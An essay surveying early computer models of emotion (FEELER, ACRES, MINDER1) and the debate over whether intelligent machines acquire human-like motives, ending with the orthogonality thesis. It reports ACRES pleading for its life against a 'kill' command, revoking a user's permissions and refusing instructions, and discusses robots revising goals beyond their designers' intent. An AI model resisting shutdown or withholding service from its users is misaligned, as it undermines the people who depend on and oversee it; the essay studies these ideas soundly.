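Rolf Pfeifer's *A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior*, a three-page paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 1982 conference, described a program called FEELER. Pfeifer was then working at Carnegie-Mellon University, and Simon commented on a draft. FEELER consists largely of rules that pair conditions with actions. A rule is applied only when all its conditions are present in working memory, which holds a running model of the program's situation. A second working memory holds a simple stand-in for bodily arousal, so that thoughts and arousal can fade at different rates. Pfeifer assumed that an emotion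 needs both arousal and a belief about which event caused it.

In FEELER's main example, the program is carrying out a plan for a plane trip when the taxi gets a flat tyre. It calculates the rise in arousal by multiplying the surprise of the interruption by its importance. With invented values between 0 and 1, a flat tyre with a surprise of 0.9 and an importance of 0.8 raises arousal by 0.72. On an idle drive, where the importance is 0.1, the same flat tyre raises it by 0.09. If the program added the two numbers instead, the flat tyre on the idle drive would raise arousal more than half as much as the one that threatened the flight.

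Arousal sets the strength of the emotion, and other rules determine which emotion it is. The rule for anger applies only when the situation is bad for the program, a person caused it, and that person was in control. Supporting rules must first establish these facts. FEELER would therefore be angry with a driver who had ignored a worn tyre, but a nail in the road would not trigger this rule. Another rule produces satisfaction when FEELER completes a stage of its plan, so a pleasant emotion can arise without any interruption.

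Once anger is in working memory, one rule directs it at anyone who comes into view, such as a blameless clerk at the check-in desk. Other rules create new goals to harm the person responsible (by yelling, for instance), reassess the anger, or count to ten while it fades. A slightly different rule could make the program infer that the driver had meant to cause harm. FEELER also stores emotions with its memories of events, and a reminder of an event can bring the emotion back.

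The same anger could therefore give FEELER both the goal of yelling at the driver and the goal of counting to ten. Pfeifer left the choice between them to a higher-level mechanism for resolving conflicts, but he listed this mechanism, along with learning and the expression of emotion, among the topics he had treated only marginally or not at all. FEELER gives a fairly clear account of how an interruption turns into anger, but it doesn't explain what an angry agent will do. Pfeifer illustrated the rules with examples but gave no measurements of the program's performance or comparisons with people.

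### A database that asks to live

Frijda and Swagerman based ACRES (Artificial Concern Realisation System), a program from the University of Amsterdam, on Frijda's theory that emotions are what we see when a system with several concerns operates in an uncertain world (*Can computers feel?*, 1987). A concern is a deep, lasting need, close to what others call a permanent top-level goal. On this theory, a system has to detect events relevant to its concerns, signal their relevance to the part that selects actions, and let an urgent goal take priority over what it is doing.

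The program's ordinary job was to answer questions using a database, which happened to be about emotions. The person at the keyboard served as its unpredictable environment.

| Concern, most important first | What brings it into play | Treated as emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | The user types "kill" | Yes |
| Prompt input | The user pauses before typing | Yes |
| Accurate input | The user makes typing errors | Yes |
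| Varied input | The user repeats a command | Yes |
| Serving requests | The user asks for data | No |
| Switching debugging on or off | The user types the command | No |

Each concern has a condition that activates it and a ready-made reaction. ACRES compares an event with the conditions, and if the match is strong, it passes the reaction to a planner, which finds a way to carry it out, usually by printing a message. For example, when the user types too slowly, ACRES complains about having to wait. The complaint is meant both to express a state and to change the user's behaviour. A user who keeps ignoring such messages first loses permission to change the database and then permission to read it.

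Frijda and Swagerman counted four kinds of response as emotional: social signals, changes in the resources ACRES gives the user, interruptions of its current task, and refusals to accept instructions. The last three go beyond printed complaints because they affect what the program does for the user.

In *Analysis of a computer model of emotions* (also available as *Analysis of a model of emotions*), Moffat, Frijda and Phaf (1993) later examined the behaviour of ACRES and traced its oddities to the code. The chapter includes a session of fifteen inputs by a user trying to bore the program. He asked for some data, turned debugging on, and then seven times in a row typed the command to turn it off, sometimes after a pause. ACRES complained about his slowness and lack of variety and came to treat him as an unfriendly threat. When he asked it to name its last emotion, it reported self-hatred at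 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%.

He later typed "kill", which ends the session only if the user enters it twice. ACRES printed a plea for its life and an instruction to type "live". He tried the debugging command again, but ACRES printed the same plea, because survival ranked above everything else. When he finally typed "live", it printed a message thanking him and wishing him a happy life. Survival is a concern in its own right for ACRES, whereas Toda's Fungus-Eater protects itself only to collect more uranium.

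Moffat and colleagues thought the program's names for its emotions mostly matched its behaviour. Anger suits a program that is scolding a slow typist, but it is hard to see why self-hatred should score higher than anger.

### What ACRES lacked

The analysis listed thirteen requirements for a model of emotion. For example, the program should have a real task besides being emotional, some power over its surroundings, and several concerns of unequal importance. It should also keep track of its own emotions and behave accordingly. Moffat drew up the list after Swagerman wrote the program, and the chapter acknowledges that this makes the comparison partly circular.

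ACRES met most of the requirements. It only partly met the requirement to spend less effort on minor concerns, and it failed two others. It could not detect when a situation was too urgent for careful planning, and its emotions did not vary properly in intensity, despite the percentages it printed. The first failure is more serious for a theory of this kind, because Simon proposed interrupts to deal with urgent needs. ACRES ranked its concerns by importance, but insistence is supposed to reflect urgency as well.

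Other faults appeared only when the program ran. ACRES could be angry with the user one minute and happy the next. Human moods change more gradually, partly because the body's chemistry changes more slowly than thoughts do. ACRES had no body and almost no memory, so each new event could undo the effect of the last. Moffat and colleagues suggested that even a short-term memory for its current goals would steady its emotions.

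Someone who quickly typed the same command over and over received both praise, "YOU DO NOT KEEP ME WAITING. FINE!", and a complaint that the instructions had too little variety. Each message is reasonable, but together they confuse the person whose behaviour they are supposed to change. The concerns for speed and variety had each produced a reaction, and nothing checked whether the reactions conflicted.

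Moffat and colleagues traced this fault to the planner. Like most planners of the time, it was a separate subroutine that received a goal and returned a finished plan, so the other concerns couldn't evaluate a plan until it was finished. The researchers proposed letting all the concerns evaluate unfinished plans. This would also help to explain how people control their emotions. An employee who is furious with an incompetent boss may start planning what to say to him, but the wish to keep the job should stop the plan before the employee speaks.

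ACRES also used the same words for the same complaint every time, because it never checked whether the complaint had worked. Moffat and colleagues wanted it to monitor the results of its actions and to begin with a quick reaction, turning to slower planning if that failed. To do this, it would need to predict events, which would also make surprise possible, and to estimate how long it had to act and how long planning would take. They admitted that such estimates are hard to build in, since often the best way to find out how long a procedure takes is to run it.

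### When a motive becomes an emotion

The program classed a concern as emotional if its importance was above a threshold. Four of the six concerns were above it, but the program processed all six in the same way. Lowering the threshold would have made a request for data an emotional concern without any other change to the code.

Moffat and colleagues proposed a better distinction between motives and emotions. Hunger motivates an animal to look for food, and if the usual search works, hunger remains only a motive. If the animal finds nothing, or expects to find nothing, the problem takes up much more of its effort and attention. They would say an emotion arises at that point, perhaps anger at first and despair later. If someone then offers the animal food, it feels enormous relief, even though it may be no hungrier than when it set out.

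This proposal handles some of the cases that troubled Simon's definition. For example, when a doorbell interrupts a cook, answering the door is easy, so the interruption need not cause an emotion. The proposal works less well for quiet pleasures, because someone moved by a piece of music has not had a habitual response fail and may face no difficult problem. The chapter describes the proposal in words and reports no program that used it.

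The evidence for ACRES is also thin. Moffat and colleagues found its emotional behaviour plausible and said its messages seemed to make people type faster, but they described this as an informal illustration. They could easily have tested the effect on typing by switching off the messages for half the users and recording everyone's typing speed.

### Emotions stored as numbers

PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a paranoid patient in typed conversations. It kept numerical levels for states such as fear, anger and mistrust. Remarks that it classed as threatening raised these levels, which then influenced its replies. Its anger was therefore a value that the programmer had provided, along with rules for changing and using it.

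Later programs used numbers in more elaborate ways. According to *Emotion Research*, an online survey edited by Eva Hudlicka, the 1987 program DAYDREAMER represented emotions as positive or negative amounts of arousal. Its overall state depended on how well its goals were going and the weight of each goal. For instance, if a goal with a weight of 3 had succeeded and one with a weight of 5 had failed, a simple sum would give −2. This state affected the program's memory, planning, learning and choice of daydreams.

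Giving emotions numerical strengths can also prevent the mood swings of ACRES. In the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon, which aimed to create believable characters for virtual worlds, emotions built up from several weak events or one strong one and then decayed. Suppose an insult gives a character 80 points of anger, and the anger halves every minute. If a compliment a minute later produces 30 points of pleasure, the character still has 40 points of anger and may well answer coldly. ACRES could be pleased by the compliment because it would have almost no record of the insult.

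A numerical model can have the opposite fault of finding an emotion in every situation. The psychologist Klaus Scherer built a program that describes a situation by its values on fifteen dimensions and finds the stored emotion with the most similar pattern. *Emotion Research* recounts that Chwelos and Oatley objected in 1994 that the program couldn't give the answer "no emotion", since some pattern is always nearest, however poor the match. Setting a minimum standard for the match would fix this, and ACRES already required a strong match before it reacted.

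A stored number, like the variable called "angry" in the models that Sloman called shallow, doesn't explain an emotion's effects. If a rule makes a character work more slowly when its anger exceeds 50, the programmer has only specified that anger interferes with work.

### The nursemaid on a computer

Beaudoin was already trying to implement the nursemaid when he and Sloman published their proposal in 1991. By March 1996, according to *Emotion Research*, the Birmingham group had implemented only small parts of its architecture, for exploration. The group had borrowed the Oz project's "broad and shallow" method, in which a programmer first builds simple versions of many parts of a mind, so that they can interact, and improves them later.

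*MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997) described a program with motives that ran in a simulated nursery. Margaret Boden explains its task in a chapter of *From Animals to Robots and Back*, edited by Wyatt, Petters and Hogg. A simulated nursemaid looks after the babies alone, without the nannies of the 1991 design. She has to feed them, try to keep them out of the ditches, and take any baby that falls in to a first-aid station. Her seven possible motives are to feed a baby, put one behind a fence, take one out of a ditch, move one away from the edge, patrol the ditch, build a fence, and wander if nothing else needs doing.

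The program has to revise its priorities as the babies move about unpredictably. A baby at the edge of a ditch comes before a hungry one, so the nursemaid may interrupt a feed to prevent a fall. But hunger becomes more urgent with time, and the baby that has waited longest should eat first. Boden reports that with more babies, the nursemaid's anxieties increased and her performance got worse.

Any worker with too many jobs will fall behind, so the worse performance is not in itself evidence of perturbance. If a feed takes 5 minutes and each baby needs one every 20 minutes, the nursemaid can just manage four babies. With a fifth, she will fall behind even if she has perfect control of her attention. An investigator looking for perturbance would need to study her under a load she could otherwise handle. Suppose she has four babies, but during each feed she has to reject the same three postponed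 motives, and each rejection takes a minute. A feed now takes 8 minutes, so four feeds take 32 minutes when she has only 20, and she falls behind because of the recurring motives rather than the amount of work.

Wright and Sloman concluded that perturbance can emerge from the interaction of the program's parts. In PARRY, by contrast, the programmer supplied a variable for the emotion itself. Wright and Sloman called their architecture "protoemotional" and said that MINDER1 only partly implemented their design for processing motives and controlling attention. Boden likewise judged that the MINDER programs modelled a "very limited subset" of Sloman's theory of the mind.

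The nursery also simplified the problem of limited time. The group developed a programming toolkit, SIM_AGENT, in connection with this work. Sloman and Poli explained that they were mainly concerned with simulated time, which advances in separate steps. The program can hold the clock until every agent has finished its turn, however long the computer takes. A nursemaid is then short of time to think only if the designer limits how much thinking fits into each step. This is a sensible way to study limited resources, but the pressure on the agent, and so perhaps how often perturbance occurs, depends partly on a setting the designer chose.

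### From a program to a mind

Wright and colleagues argued in 1996 that designs for working systems can clarify old concepts and produce new ones. Running such a design can also expose consequences that the designer missed, such as the conflicting messages from ACRES.

A single successful run can also prove that something is possible. If perturbance arises in MINDER1 without a component for producing it, then such a component is not always necessary. Another design might still manage the same nursery without perturbance.

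Running one of these programs does not show that people work the same way, since different designs can produce similar behaviour. FEELER generates anger at a taxi driver from beliefs about blame, while ACRES generates anger at a slow typist by matching events to concerns. Evidence about people would have to come from testing cases where the designs lead to different predictions, such as how long anger lasts after its cause has gone or whether it spreads to bystanders.

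The programs are also poor forecasts of what future machines will want. ACRES produced pleas for its life because its programmer had put survival at the top of a list of priorities. If he had put it at the bottom, the program would have given a request to switch off debugging priority over survival.

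## Whether human-like motives come with intelligence

The programmer who put survival at the top of ACRES's list could have put it anywhere on the list. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford University's AI laboratory, thought the designers of far more intelligent machines would have similar freedom and should not use it to copy human beings. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that intelligent behaviour would not require "human-like motivational structures" such as love and hate. The sentence already appears in a December 1976 draft, more than four years before Sloman and Croucher's paper.

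### What a Martian would share with us

McCarthy distinguished the structure of the human intellect from the structure of human motives. He thought the problems people face largely determined how their intellect works, so a Martian or a machine would need similar structures to solve similar problems. But human motives seemed to him to have many accidental features, which a Martian might lack and a programmer would not want to copy.

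McCarthy supported the point about intellect with an example set in Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on only if two or three are. Patterns in this grid can work as computers and copy themselves. He imagined robots made of such patterns, cooperating and competing. Each robot could know all the laws of its world and how that world began, but it couldn't calculate what the other robots would do next, because any simulation it ran would be slower than the world itself. McCarthy claimed, though he admitted he had no idea how to prove it, that a successful robot would have to attribute purposes and beliefs to the others. It could then expect them to do whatever they believed would achieve their goals.

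If McCarthy was right, even creatures that live on a grid would need part of our psychology. But the example doesn't show what their purposes would be, and he wrote that his paper was not the place to argue for his view of motives. Some human motives may be less accidental than he supposed. If rivals knew that a Life robot would retaliate no matter how much that harmed it, they might leave it alone, so something like vengefulness could be useful to any creature with competitors.

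McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature, and that it can believe the room is too hot, too cold or all right. A machine can have goals in this thin sense without loving or hating anything. He also came close to the orthogonality thesis when he suggested that a machine with arbitrarily high problem-solving ability might need none of the beliefs that make moral judgement possible, such as the belief that an action would harm someone.

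McCarthy thought that programmers could probably give a computer love and hate if they wanted to, because our everyday notions of these emotions translate readily into programs. One of his notes makes this sound harder. Margaret Boden had discussed how a program might simulate the psychologist William McDougall's theory, and her diagrams showed complex sentiments such as reverence as combinations of simpler emotions. McCarthy objected that reverence must have a more complex structure that includes, for instance, the beliefs one person ascribes to another. Sloman similarly held that being angry with someone involves beliefs about what that person knew.

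The essay *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, also holds that AIs are unlikely to have human emotions and desires, even though emotions are useful and sometimes critical in the human brain. But it treats this as bad news, in reply to people who hope that a superintelligent machine would come to care about humans and all other sentient beings. McCarthy thought much more about the trouble that human-like motives would cause than about what might go wrong without them.

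### Emotions as gates

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, proposed giving robots substantial knowledge of their own minds. For example, a robot will often have to recognise that its memory does not contain the answer to a question and that it must look elsewhere. But he did not want robots to have every feature of human consciousness. In the section "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions," reprinted in the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011), he took Sloman and Croucher to mean that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours. He replied that engineers could build robots with such emotions, but only through a special effort, separate from making them intelligent.

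McCarthy's argument starts from attention. People reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time, and they often draw conclusions that they would withdraw if they had more information in mind. Suppose Paul, who took the credit for Marta's course, walks past her without a greeting, and she concludes that he is snubbing her. She would not have concluded this if she had remembered that he broke his glasses that morning. On McCarthy's account, her anger brings to mind ideas about Paul and ways of attacking him, but it has no tendency to bring up the glasses.

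McCarthy supposed that hormones and similar substances open gates in the brain, each of which lets in a whole class of beliefs. His example was a paranoid man who believes that the CIA is following him and influencing him with radio waves. The man can lose this belief when he takes his medicine and regain it when he stops. The chemicals in his blood can't contain a theory about the CIA, but they can let in his brain's stored ideas about threats. McCarthy thought that such gates suit simpler animals and that we inherited them. A robot has no animal ancestors, so somebody would have to build the gates on purpose.

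The example is reasonable evidence that chemistry affects which beliefs come to mind. It is weaker evidence about emotion in general, since paranoia, unlike Marta's anger, is an illness. Even if human emotions do work through chemical gates, it follows only that designers would need to do special work to give a robot that kind of gate. The robot might control its attention in some other way that had similar effects.

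McCarthy sketched a robot that would keep a number for its level of fear, and this number would influence which sentences enter its short-term memory. Sloman had objected in his 1978 book to programs that represent hunger by a number. He pointed out that hungry people in some communities will happily eat caterpillars or locusts, while people in others find them unappetising even when very hungry. McCarthy's design partly escapes this objection because what enters the robot's short-term memory also depends on what it has learned, so two equally frightened robots could think of quite different dangers.

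### Where the two men disagree

Part of the dispute comes from a misreading. The 1981 paper claimed only that emotional states would be possible, as Sloman later insisted. Readers could easily miss that limit in 1990, when Sloman simply answered "Yes" to the suggestion that emotions might emerge from what a system needs to survive.

McCarthy and Sloman also used the word "emotion" differently. For McCarthy, an emotion changes which ideas a person has available for reasoning. For Sloman, it is a disturbance of the kind fast interrupts can cause. Both definitions concern the limits of attention, so their views are closer than their conclusions suggest. McCarthy accepted that people reason with only a few of their ideas at once and that various processes bring in the rest. A robot that reasons this way will need some mechanism to select which ideas come in, even if that mechanism isn't modeled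 on hormones.

McCarthy wrote that if a robot is supposed to act against people who do harm, this should be one of its goals, ranked together with the others. He used "panic" to mean reacting directly to a perception of danger instead of reasoning about it.

Sloman's argument depends on cases where a robot doesn't have enough time to rank its goals. Suppose that a delivery robot has 40 goals and needs a twentieth of a second to weigh a new danger against each of them, or two seconds in total. A bicycle 9 metres away, approaching at 6 metres per second, will reach it in a second and a half. The robot therefore needs a quick rule, such as stepping aside for anything fast within 10 metres. The rule will sometimes make it step aside, and perhaps drop its parcel, for a bicycle that would have passed safely. A computer ten times as fast would finish the ranking in a fifth of a second, so how often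 a robot has to rely on such rules depends partly on engineering.

McCarthy could accept the quick rule and still deny that stepping aside is an emotion. The rule brings a single idea to the robot's attention, whereas anger would bring a whole class of them, such as ways to hurt the cyclist. Sloman could agree, since in his theory the kinds of emotion an agent can have depend on the rest of its architecture.

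Even when McCarthy and Sloman agree on terms, they differ over whether an agent that relies on quick rules can keep the rules' mistakes from causing lasting disturbances. McCarthy assumed that a robot could manage its attention rationally, but his reply describes no mechanism that would do so in time. Sloman had a general argument for expecting trouble, and his group later built a small simulated nursery, but neither shows how much trouble a good designer would have to accept. It would be good evidence for McCarthy if a robot with the same limits on its thinking as MINDER1 looked after a crowded nursery equally well without ever falling into perturbance.

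### Goals that outlive their reasons

McCarthy also wrote that a robot's subgoals should never come to dominate the larger goals that produced them. He had noticed that people adopt ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and that these ideas can become independent of the wish to please. He wrote that designers should not build this kind of independence into robots.

The rule is sound in simple cases, and it would have stopped the man who kept saving after he gave up the idea of a house. But McCarthy's own example is a strange choice. Most people would say that a woman who learned to tell the truth to please her parents, and who still tells it after they have died, has grown up well. A robot that followed McCarthy's rule and learned honesty only to please its owner would have to lie whenever a lie pleased the owner more.

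McCarthy might have accepted this drawback, because a robot that sticks to its original goals is easier to predict. His rule also depends on there being larger goals. If a robot has several motives that serve no larger goal, as Sloman thought people do, the rule can't determine which of them should dominate.

Sloman had taken a very different view of changing motives in his 1978 book. In the epilogue, he wrote that nobody would be able to design really helpful servants without giving them desires, attitudes and emotions. These servants would sometimes have to feel great urgency when things were going wrong. Some would also have to develop their motives in light of experience to cope wisely with new situations, including changes in personal relations. He recognised that they might then acquire aims their designers had not foreseen.

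In an earlier chapter of the book, Sloman wrote that a robot needs some desires at the start but need not keep them. Over a long history of interacting with people and things, it could revise its goals, the rules by which it produces and compares goals, and even the mechanisms that make the revisions. Eventually its designers might not recognise it. Sloman thought such a robot would be acting on its own motives rather than its designers', and that it was unclear what more anyone could want from freedom.

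Sloman's argument from changing situations is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a robot looks after a three-year-old and wants to keep her in sight all day. She would find that unbearable at fifteen, so the robot has to lose the wish by then. McCarthy could reply that the robot needs only one lasting goal, the girl's welfare. It would watch her closely when she was three and leave her alone when she was fifteen, and only its subgoals would have changed. Sloman would then have to argue that nobody can specify a person's welfare well enough in advance, so the robot has to go on learning what to want as well as how to get it. This claim about the limits of designers is plausible, but the epilogue doesn't argue for it.

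### Whether to limit what robots want

McCarthy's remaining reason for leaving emotions out was that people, beginning with children, would react to visibly sad, bored or angry robots as persons. He thought the robots would then probably acquire some status in a human society that was "complicated enough already." In 1979 he had already thought that people probably should not build machines that could deserve blame or have rights, even once it became possible. In his unfinished popular article *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he pointed out that people already have trouble working out their duties to one another and to animals, and asked who would want "a bunch of whining robots" that have to go to jail when they behave badly.

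Sloman's epilogue considers the same prospect from the robots' side. He thought people would probably not admit young robots, "thirsty for knowledge", to schools and universities, let them vote, or give them equal chances of employment. People might suppress the robots by force or, perhaps worse, limit their desires and intellectual potential to protect human interests. He compared this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state manufactures people with limited minds. Many readers find that abhorrent but would not object to treating robots the same way, and Sloman asked whether it was too extreme to call this racialism. He doubted that people were fit to look after a new form of life.

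In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must obey laws that forbid them to harm people and require them to follow human orders. Sloman later wrote an essay titled "Why Asimov's laws of robotics are unethical." His worry in the epilogue applies naturally to such laws, since they restrict robots for people's benefit, whatever the robots may want.

McCarthy could object that the comparison with Huxley fails. A kettle has no desires, but nobody has deprived it of any, and the same might be true of a robot whose designers never gave it human motives. Huxley's state, by contrast, stops embryos from growing into people with ordinary desires, as they otherwise would have.

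The objection holds only if McCarthy was right that human-like motives take special effort, because then a designer who leaves them out has taken nothing away. If Sloman was right that really helpful machines have to develop desires of their own, a designer who wants to keep them obedient may have to suppress desires that would otherwise have developed, which is much closer to what happens in the novel. Their moral disagreement therefore depends partly on how minds work. It also depends on whether a robot's desires would matter morally, a question that neither the 1995 reply nor the epilogue settles.

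### Learning emotions from human writing

McCarthy's advice about sympathy concerns what a robot shows more than how it works. A program as simple as ACRES could plead for its life, and a robot could be in a state of perturbance without showing it. The difference between showing an emotion and having one matters more with language models, which are trained on very large amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. People often write about fear, love and revenge, so a model that predicts their words well has to learn how frightened or vengeful people talk and what they tend to do next.

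A language model can learn the patterns of human emotion before it has dealt with anyone, and without a designer writing a rule for fear. Neither McCarthy's account nor Sloman's covers this route very well. McCarthy expected machines to learn about others' motives and use that knowledge to pursue their own goals. His Life robots could get their ideas about one another's purposes from a designer, or work them out from experience and pass them on through an "educational system." Sloman expected a robot's motives to grow out of its dealings with people, but from a starting set that a designer had supplied.

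Researchers have looked for these patterns inside vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes experiments with "emotion vectors." A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and an emotion vector is a direction in those numbers that goes with one emotion, such as anger. In a technique called steering, the researchers added such a vector to the model's internal activity while it interpreted a photograph.

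Steering changed the emotion the model identified in an average of 47% of photographs of faces, but changed its judgement of the person's gender in only 2%. The vectors therefore did not simply disrupt the model's judgements in general. The comparison somewhat overstates how specific the effect was to emotion, though, because gender is often easier to judge from a photograph, and a small influence is more likely to change an uncertain answer than a confident one.

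The researchers then replaced the vectors they had derived from images with vectors derived from text in the same model. The two kinds had similar effects on how the model read faces, even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This suggests that what the model has learned about an emotion from words is connected to what it has learned from pictures, as one would expect of a general concept.

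Steering with vectors for anger and fear also made the model more likely to call what it saw dangerous, and steering with the vector for happiness made it more likely to call it safe. This looks a little like McCarthy's gate, in which a single number for fear brings a whole class of ideas to mind. A simpler possibility is that the steered model sees the face as frightened and reasonably takes that as a sign of danger.

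The experiments are good evidence that these models have usable concepts of emotion, but not that they have emotions, because a detective can recognise a murderer's rage without sharing it. To find out whether a model has something closer to anger, researchers would need to steer it while it worked on a task of its own and see whether its choices changed. They would also need to find the same pattern of activity arising without steering. By McCarthy's definition, a pattern that arose this way and changed which ideas the model used would be at least a simple emotion. By Sloman's, it would also have to disturb something else the model was trying to do.

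Concept and motive may be harder to separate in a language model than in the robots that McCarthy and Sloman imagined. In Sloman's robot with the ball, the same sentence was a belief or a desire depending on which store held it. A language model that continues a letter from a furious man uses what it has learned about fury to write furious sentences. If the same model controls a robot, the robot may sound angry, and perhaps act angrily, although nobody decided that it should.

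This would weaken McCarthy's claim that human-like emotions take special effort to produce, at least as it applies to their outward signs. It would not confirm Sloman's argument, since the signs would come from imitating people and not from having too little time to deal with competing motives. It would also reverse the task McCarthy set for designers, who would need special effort to train out signs of sadness and boredom if they wanted a robot that never seemed sad or bored.

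## Comparison with the claim that intelligence and final goals separate

In 1979 McCarthy had only suggested that a machine might be extremely good at solving problems without having the beliefs that moral judgement requires. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed a more general version of this idea, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He described a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular goal. According to the thesis, more or less every point represents a possible agent.

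One of Bostrom's examples was a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He found such a machine easy to conceive of. A more intelligent version would be better at counting sand, but it would not take up something more worthwhile. Bostrom warned against assuming that an intelligent machine must have humanlike motives, because human minds form only a small cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, for example, seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical in design.

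Intelligence here means only skill at achieving goals, so an intelligent agent can have strange preferences. Bostrom used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning for what he wants, for example by scheduling all his dental work on Tuesdays.

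### What "more or less" leaves out

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. The goal may also have to be connected to the processes that make the agent's decisions, which could require some intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but began by conceding that it is false if "taken literally." He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, since an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks its goal can't act intelligently. He argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

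Armstrong's version is about which agents could exist. It doesn't imply that anyone could change an existing agent's goal without affecting its intelligence.

Whether intelligence and goals can be combined freely also depends on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, from a weak one, that they are compatible in some environment. If machines could read one another's goals and destroyed any machine whose goal was to make paperclips, an intelligent machine with that goal might replace it to survive, perhaps with one that would still lead to some paperclips. Intelligent machines in that world would not keep the goal of making paperclips for long, which counts against the strong thesis but not the weak one.

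Even the strong thesis doesn't predict what machines will want. Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, likewise treats the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, not about which ones researchers would want to build.

### Arguments for the thesis

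The simplest argument is based on what a planner does. A machine that wants paperclips has to work out how many a given plan would produce, then search for a plan that produces many. Arbital points out that neither task presents any special difficulty. The machine needs no reward for making paperclips because it wants them, just as Sloman's robot returned the ball to the mat without expecting a reward.

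Armstrong added an argument from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that earns as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined a similar agent, with unlimited resources, designing a machine that could exist in our world and would share its goal. A critic who thinks no efficient machine could have that goal must hold that even this designer would fail. Armstrong acknowledged that such examples only illustrate how strong a claim the critic is making. They don't refute it, because the designer would fail if the machine were impossible.

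Armstrong also pointed to the variety of human goals. Highly intelligent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and other people have included saints, serial killers and foot fetishists. If engineers can build a human-level AI at all, he thought, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had. This is reasonable for human-level machines, but it is weaker evidence about goals far from human ones because, on Bostrom's own account, Darwin's and Newton's minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

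Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose a machine of ordinary human intelligence wants to collect matchboxes. It thinks of several things it could do, asks the Oracle what would result from each, and picks the one that would bring in the most matchboxes. Together they amount to a superintelligent matchbox collector. The same Oracle would also help a machine that collects stamps. A critic who thinks a superintelligent system can't have such goals therefore has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why it would refuse to help.

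Some critics expect all very intelligent machines to converge on a few goals, whatever their designers intended. Armstrong replied that designers who foresaw this would do all they could to prevent it, and that machines which improved themselves would try to preserve their goals. If designers do fail to give machines the goals they want, the machines' goals might just as easily become more varied. He quoted an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

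Current training methods give some support to the claim that intelligence and final goals separate. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that engineers can train a system to do well by more or less any reward function. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever, skilfully pursuing a pointless aim. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks whatever the reward. If only certain rewards can teach such broad ability, they will indirectly limit the system's goals.

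### What Hume's claim does and doesn't show

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A thirsty man who learns that a well is dry will look for another only because he wants water.

In his 2009 note, Sloman accepted Hume's claim only in the sense that some mechanism has to select what an agent does, whether or not the agent expects a reward. On this reading, the claim applies to robots as well as people.

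It is also much weaker than the orthogonality thesis, as the two claims show when set side by side:

- Hume's claim, as Sloman read it: every agent that acts has some mechanism that selects what it will do.
- The orthogonality thesis: for more or less every level of intelligence and every final goal, there could be an agent that has both.

Sloman's claim that a mind needs a mechanism to select its actions can be true even if intelligence and final goals are not separate. Suppose that every mind above a certain level of intelligence inevitably came to care only about discovering new truths. Each would have the mechanism Sloman requires, but none could devote itself to counting sand.

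Hume made another claim that is closer to the thesis, that it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. If he was right, reasoning can't show that a final goal is a mistake. But his claim is about what reason can criticise, and an intelligent mind might be unable to have some of the goals that reason can't criticise.

Bostrom used Hume's first claim, that beliefs alone can't motivate, mainly to defend against an objection. A critic might argue that enough intelligence leads to certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs produce matching motives. If Hume is right, the beliefs would not produce those motives by themselves.

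But Bostrom didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal it was designed to have.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate

Dung attributes a more careful form of the critic's argument to Olle Häggström. It assumes that some moral claims are objectively true (moral realism), that a superintelligent machine could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right necessarily has at least a minimal motivation to do it (motivational internalism; *Meta-ethics and AI*, 2026). Together these assumptions seem to imply that a superintelligent machine would be motivated to act morally. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly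 concludes that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

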